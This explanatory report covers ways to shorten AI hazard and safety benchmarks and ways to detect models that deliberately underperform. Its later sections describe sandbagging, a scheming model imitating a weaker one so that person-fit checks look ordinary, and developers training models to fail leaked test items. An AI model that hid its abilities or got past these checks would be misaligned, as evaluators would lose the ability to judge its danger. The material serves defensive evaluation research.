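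How the benchmarks were combined mattered more than how the items were chosen. Models score well on one of the eight, OR-Bench-Hard, by answering harmless requests that look dangerous, so strict models do badly on it and well on the refusal tests. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues averaged all eight scores unchanged, 25 random items recovered the ranking with a correlation of 0.65. Reversing the OR-Bench-Hard score raised this to 0.82, a bigger gain than any selection method achieved. The same mistake is easy to make with hazard benchmarks. Some evaluators score WMDP so that a model does better by knowing less, while a model does better on Cybench by completing attacks, so the two scores would partly cancel out in an average.

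These eight benchmarks test refusal, over-refusal and truthfulness, not whether a model could help someone build a weapon or break into a network. The results don't show whether short tests would work equally well for dangerous capabilities, and there are reasons to doubt that they would. Guessing makes four-choice questions less informative, agentic benchmarks have far fewer items to choose from, and few evaluators have 192 models to calibrate a hazard test on.

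### A short version of WMDP's biology questions

Spagliardi and colleagues provide more direct evidence, because one of their six benchmarks was the biology part of WMDP. For each benchmark, they held out ten models, used the others to choose a short set of items, and measured how well that set ranked the held-out models. They averaged the results over 70 to 100 random splits. The table shows the rank correlations at the length where adaptive testing first reached 0.90, or at the longest length they tried if it never reached 0.90.

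| Benchmark | Items kept | Adaptive | Fixed set, built one item at a time | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 (adversarial prompts) | 6 of 5,694 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team (provocations) | 51 of 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 17 of 400 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench (multiple-choice safety questions) | over 3,000 of 11,435 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.97 |
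| SimpleSafetyTests (harmful requests) | 20 of 100 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (biology) | 78 of 1,273 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

On WMDP, the rank correlation was 0.90 with adaptive testing and 0.86 with randomly chosen items. With ten held-out models, that difference equals about three swaps between neighbours in the ranking. The fixed set did no better than random items, although a version with quotas for easy and hard items reached 0.87. The longest test on which adaptive testing was still ahead had 234 items, and the correlations there were 0.92 and 0.91. So an evaluator could replace WMDP's 1,273 biology questions with a few hundred random ones and get almost the same ranking, without calibrating any items.

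The small advantage may be due to the calibration. Spagliardi and colleagues had only 29 models for WMDP and SafetyBench, and holding out ten left 19 for choosing the items. They also used a 2PL, which has no guessing parameter, on four-choice questions. When they ranked models on the same number of random WMDP questions, plain percentages did better than fitted abilities, by 0.86 to 0.80, which suggests that the item parameters were poor. Part of this gap arises because the target ranking also used plain percentages, but on the other five benchmarks the two ways of scoring random items differed by no more than 0.01 at the lengths in the table.

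On SafetyBench, more than 3,000 adaptively chosen items ranked the models less well than about 550 random ones, probably because 19 models are too few to identify which of the 11,435 items really discriminate well between models. With a better panel of models, adaptive testing might do much better on both tests.

The same problem is worse for agentic tasks. *cua-speedrun* (2026) compared ways of choosing 32 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of 295 tasks on a desktop computer. It used nine models, leaving out one at a time and calibrating on the other eight. A selection method inspired by item response theory had an average error of 8.1 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for random selection and 5.1 for random selection with a quota for each level of difficulty.

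### Why random sets are hard to beat

A full score is an average in which every item counts equally, so a random sample of items estimates it without bias. The most informative items aren't typical of the benchmark, so a program has to convert the result on them into a full score, which adds error. Spagliardi and colleagues suggest another cause. A benchmark has only a few highly discriminating items, so deliberate selection soon runs out of them, while a random set includes more of them by chance as it grows.

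*Random Is Almost Enough?* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared random sets of test items with the tinyBenchmarks method on 70 benchmarks, ten of them agentic. On text benchmarks, random sets estimated the full benchmark score with an average error of 3.5 percentage points, versus 3.7 for tinyBenchmarks. On agentic benchmarks, the errors were 6.1 and 6.3 points. Most random sets gave good estimates, but a few were far off.

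The bad draws happen because models tend to pass and fail the same items. If a draw happens to contain too many easy items, every model's score rises together. The standard deviation of this shared shift is approximately

$$s = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{N-k}{k(N-1)}}\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{M}}$$

where $N$ is the number of items in the benchmark, $k$ the number kept, $M$ the number of models, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of a model's scores across the items, and $\rho$ the average correlation between two models' scores on the same items. Suppose an evaluator draws 100 of WMDP's 1,273 biology questions, with $\sigma = 0.43$ and $\rho = 0.3$. With 29 models the shared shift has a standard deviation of 2.4 percentage points. With an unlimited number of models it would still be 2.3, so testing more models barely helps.

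The shift hardly affects rankings, because it moves all the models in the same direction, but it matters a great deal for a danger threshold. In this example, about one draw in twenty would make every model look at least 4.6 points more or less capable than it is. A model just above a threshold on the full benchmark could fall below it only because of which items were drawn. Item response theory has an advantage here, because its ability estimates account for the difficulty of the chosen items, provided the difficulties are accurate.

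Ling and colleagues propose a cheaper remedy, in which the evaluator runs a few inexpensive models on a pool of items, draws many random sets from the pool, and keeps the set on which those models' average scores are closest to their averages over the whole pool. This lowered the average error from 5.5 to 4.8 points on agentic benchmarks when a tenth of the tasks were kept. The method doesn't require difficulty or discrimination estimates, so it would suit a hazard benchmark with a small panel.

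Ai2's pruning result for BenchMIRT is hard to interpret without a comparison to randomly chosen questions. Ai2 ranked the questions in its 16 benchmarks by how well they distinguished stronger from weaker models, and kept a mix of easy and hard ones. The best 10% gave nearly the same results for the models' reasoning and safety as the full set, and the best 50% often came closer. But the full set has more than 34,000 questions, so the best 10% is about 3,400, and a random set that large would probably also have worked well. Ai2 also chose the questions from the same benchmarks it had trained BenchMIRT on, so the result doesn't show that the short set would work for newer models.

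### What counts as saturated

Studies of short tests usually drop items that no longer distinguish between models, but their cutoffs differ. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed items on which all their models agreed. Spagliardi and colleagues removed items with a variance of 0.01 or less across models, which with 29 to 82 models also removes only unanimous items. Both rules keep an item even if only one old model fails it.

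*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) groups models by half-year of release and calls an item saturated if the three strongest models of the previous half-year all answer it correctly. This rule is closer to what an evaluator of frontier models wants to know, but it depends on very few answers. If each of the three models has an 80% chance of passing an item, all three will pass about half the time, and the item will count as saturated even though it still provides information about them. Several attempts per model would make the rule more reliable. Whether an item counts as saturated also depends as much on the models as on the item, as *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* stresses about its own audit of HarmBench.

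The saturation study's main finding is that saturated items can still be useful if the evaluator reads how the models solved them. The researchers gave a language model pairs of correct solutions to saturated items and asked which solution came from the more capable model. They then used these judgments to predict each model's ability on the harder items. For 16 models released in late 2025 and early 2026, the mean squared error was 0.26, compared with 1.37 for assuming that each new model was as able as the average earlier model. The square roots of these figures give typical errors of about 0.5 and 1.2 units of ability.

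The method worked on cyber tasks from Cybench and an older set of hacking challenges, with an error of 0.26 compared with 1.39. In a smaller test, removing the models' commands from the transcripts raised the error from 0.20 to 0.79. An evaluator who deletes saturated cyber tasks, or keeps only pass/fail scores, therefore loses evidence that could help distinguish between strong models.

The method also underestimated the first models trained to reason at length, which appeared in early 2025. The judgments placed their mathematical ability 2.1 to 3.0 units too low, and the earlier models' transcripts had given no basis for anticipating them. On a hazard test, an error like that would make a new kind of model look safe just when its ability had jumped. Transcripts of saturated tasks can supplement harder tasks, but it would be risky to use them as a replacement.

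### What pruning can lose

A benchmark can lose whole topics when a program selects items by information alone. The program tends to select items that correlate with the main ability the test measures, and an item on an unusual but dangerous topic may have low discrimination because it tests something different. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues saw a mild form of this. When they spread the same number of items across one pooled test instead of using a separate test for truthfulness, the rank correlation for TruthfulQA, their main truthfulness benchmark, fell from 0.73 to 0.60.

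Choosing questions at random can also leave out small topics. Only 20 of WMDP's 1,987 cyber questions concern reconnaissance, and a random set of 100 would contain none of them about 35% of the time. A quota easily fixes this. The choice of which topics get a quota should be based on the threat model, since item statistics can't show which topics an attacker needs.

To reduce testing costs, *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues, 2026) divided each item's information by the number of tokens, or pieces of text, that models typically use on it. With 65 models and 163 tasks, predicting results on unseen tasks to within seven percentage points then took 22,000 tokens instead of 141,000. On a hazard benchmark, the same rule would replace long agentic tasks with short knowledge questions, because an agentic task that uses a hundred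 times as many tokens would have to provide a hundred times the information to be selected. The short questions might measure the wrong ability, since four models in Meta's tests had almost opposite rankings on WMDP's cyber questions and on Cybench. A separate token budget for agentic tasks would keep them in the test.

Pruned sets are also tuned to the models that existed when someone chose the items. Most of the experiments held out models at random, so the held-out models were no newer or stronger on average than the ones used for calibration. The evidence on later models is mixed. The method in *tinyBenchmarks* stayed about as accurate on models from the following three months. But *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues in which random items combined with a regression beat most methods of choosing items, and those methods got worse when new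 models outperformed the old ones.

Both results can be right, because three months may not bring models far beyond the old range. Hazard evaluators mostly care about models that do go beyond it, so the better test is to choose items using older models and hold out the newest. Tasks that every current model fails are also worth keeping in reserve, although ranking items by the information they provide about current models would remove them.

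A short list is also easier to train on. If ten questions leak, a model's score changes by less than one percentage point on the full biology part of WMDP, but by up to 40 points on a list of 25 that includes them. On a hazard test the score may move in either direction, because a developer who wants a model to look safe could train it to refuse or forget only those 25 questions and leave the rest of its knowledge intact. Ai2 warns that someone could also use item estimates to remove the most informative safety questions so that an unsafe model passes.

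Adaptive testing gives only limited protection, since strong models of similar ability will receive much the same hard items. A better precaution is to keep the unused items and test each model on a fresh random sample of them. Suppose a model passes 50% of the 25 listed questions and 80% of 100 unlisted ones of similar difficulty. The gap is almost three standard errors, which would be good reason to suspect that somebody had trained the model to fail the listed questions.

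### Models that don't do their best

All of these methods assume that a model tries to answer correctly. A model that sandbags, or deliberately underperforms when it recognises an evaluation, could look harmless on a test of any length. Item response theory offers a partial check because it predicts both how many items a model of a given ability should pass and which ones.

A person-fit statistic measures how probable a test-taker's pattern of answers is, given its estimated ability. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues use a common version called $l_z$. If $P_j$ is the model's predicted chance of passing item $j$, and $x_j$ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the log-probability of the whole pattern is

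$$l = \sum_j \left[x_j \ln P_j + (1-x_j)\ln(1-P_j)\right]$$

The statistic compares this with its expected value and divides by its standard deviation:

$$l_z = \frac{l - E(l)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(l)}}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(l) = \sum_j P_j(1-P_j)\left[\ln\frac{P_j}{1-P_j}\right]^2$$

A value near zero is ordinary, and a strongly negative value means that the pattern is surprising.

For example, suppose a test has six items with discrimination 1 and difficulties of −3, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 3. Two models each pass three items, so they have the same percentage score and, under the 1PL, the same ability of 0. The first passes the three easiest items and has an $l_z$ of 0.91. The second fails the easiest item but passes those at −2, −1 and 1, and has an $l_z$ of −1.89.

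Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested this on 196 items from HarmBench. A system prompt told models that they were being evaluated and should behave with the greatest caution. A refusal counts as a success on HarmBench, so the prompt made models look safer than they normally are. The instruction applied to every item in the uniform version, only to the type of harm that the model normally handled worst in the targeted version, and only to items that contained a certain phrase in the triggered version. The researchers wrote each version as a plain instruction, as an instruction that gave the model a persona, and as one that offered an incentive.

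They flagged any run with an $l_z$ of −0.87 or lower. This threshold gives a 10% false-positive rate among the panel's 171 models when they aren't told to behave differently.

| Where the model changed its behaviour | Plain instruction | Persona | Incentive | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One type of harm | 10 of 11 | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 90% |
| Items with a trigger phrase | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 97% |
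| Every item | 2 of 11 | 2 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 35% |

Person-fit flagged 28 of 31 selective cases, but with so small a sample the true detection rate could plausibly lie anywhere from 75% to 97%. It missed most of the uniform cases because a model that becomes more cautious everywhere produces the same pattern as one that is naturally more cautious, so the formula assigns it a higher ability.

Comparing a model's estimated ability with its earlier estimate works better for uniform caution, which raised the estimate by a median of 1.69 logits, compared with 0.24 to 0.35 for the selective versions. When the team re-estimated each model's ability from 40 items, this comparison flagged 84% of the uniform runs. The two checks together caught 94–97% of the runs of each kind.

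A person-fit flag justifies a closer look but is weak evidence of sandbagging by itself. If one model in fifty sandbags selectively, and person-fit catches 93% of the sandbagging models while flagging 10% of honest ones, only about one flagged model in six is sandbagging. Other causes also produce unusual response patterns. A developer might remove virology papers from a model's training data for safety reasons, and the model would then fail easy virology questions while passing hard ones on other subjects. A provider's filter that blanks out some answers would have a similar effect. Someone has to read the answers to tell these cases apart.

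The same study also gives a way to check whether a commercial service still runs the model that evaluators tested. It compared services' answers on up to 500 chosen items with stored answers from known models, and correctly identified 13 of 14 distinct models. One service disagreed with its own answers from two months earlier on about a third of the items in TruthfulQA, while ordinary variation would explain disagreement on 2%. An evaluator could use this method to check whether a hazard result still applies to the product people are using.

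### Why hidden knowledge is a harder case

The experiment used models that followed an instruction to refuse more often. A model concealing hazardous knowledge would instead have to give wrong answers to questions it could answer correctly, or abandon tasks it could complete. No model in the study was asked to do this, and none of the benchmarks tested hazardous knowledge.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also prompted their models rather than training them to deceive. They note that prompted models may be easier to catch than scheming ones, which could vary their answers more cleverly. The most effective strategy would be to imitate a weaker model. If a model with an ability of 3 answers as a model with an ability of 1 would, passing the easy items and failing the hard ones, its $l_z$ will look ordinary by construction. The model would need a fair but not exact idea of which items are hard,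 since honest models' patterns vary too.

Comparing a model with its past ability requires an earlier estimate from a time when the model was not deliberately underperforming, and a newly trained model has none. An evaluator could instead compare the new model with its predecessor or with its own general reasoning ability, since WMDP scores normally rise with reasoning ability. Unexpectedly low hazard scores could be a sign of deliberate underperformance, but they would also appear if the developer had deliberately removed the hazardous knowledge, as a careful developer might claim to have done.

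On multiple-choice tests, a score far below chance can also be a sign of deliberate underperformance. A model that knows none of the answers and guesses at random will get about 25 of 100 four-choice questions right. It would score 10 or lower less than once in a thousand tests, so a score that low suggests that the model recognised the right answers and avoided them. This check can't detect a model that hides its knowledge by guessing at random, because its score will be close to chance.

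Transcripts might help evaluators detect deliberate underperformance on agentic tasks. If a model's successful solutions look like those of a much stronger model than its score implies, an evaluator should ask why it failed the other tasks. Evaluators could use the saturation study's method to make that comparison, but the researchers didn't test the method on models that were deliberately underperforming.

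Detecting sandbagging and shortening a test also require different items. An item that a model has a 50% chance of passing has no effect on $l_z$, because a pass and a failure are equally probable. Adaptive testing is designed to select such items. The items that contribute most to the variance of $l_z$ are ones the model is expected to pass about 92% or about 8% of the time, and a program that ranks items by information tends to delete them.

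A pruned hazard test should therefore keep some easy items. For example, if it keeps twenty tasks with discrimination 1.5 and difficulty 0, a model whose other answers indicate an ability of 3 would fail three or more of them only about once in 750 tests. Three failures would therefore justify a closer look. But a model that consistently imitates a weaker one would pass most of these tasks, and its lower scores on other tasks would make the few failures look normal.
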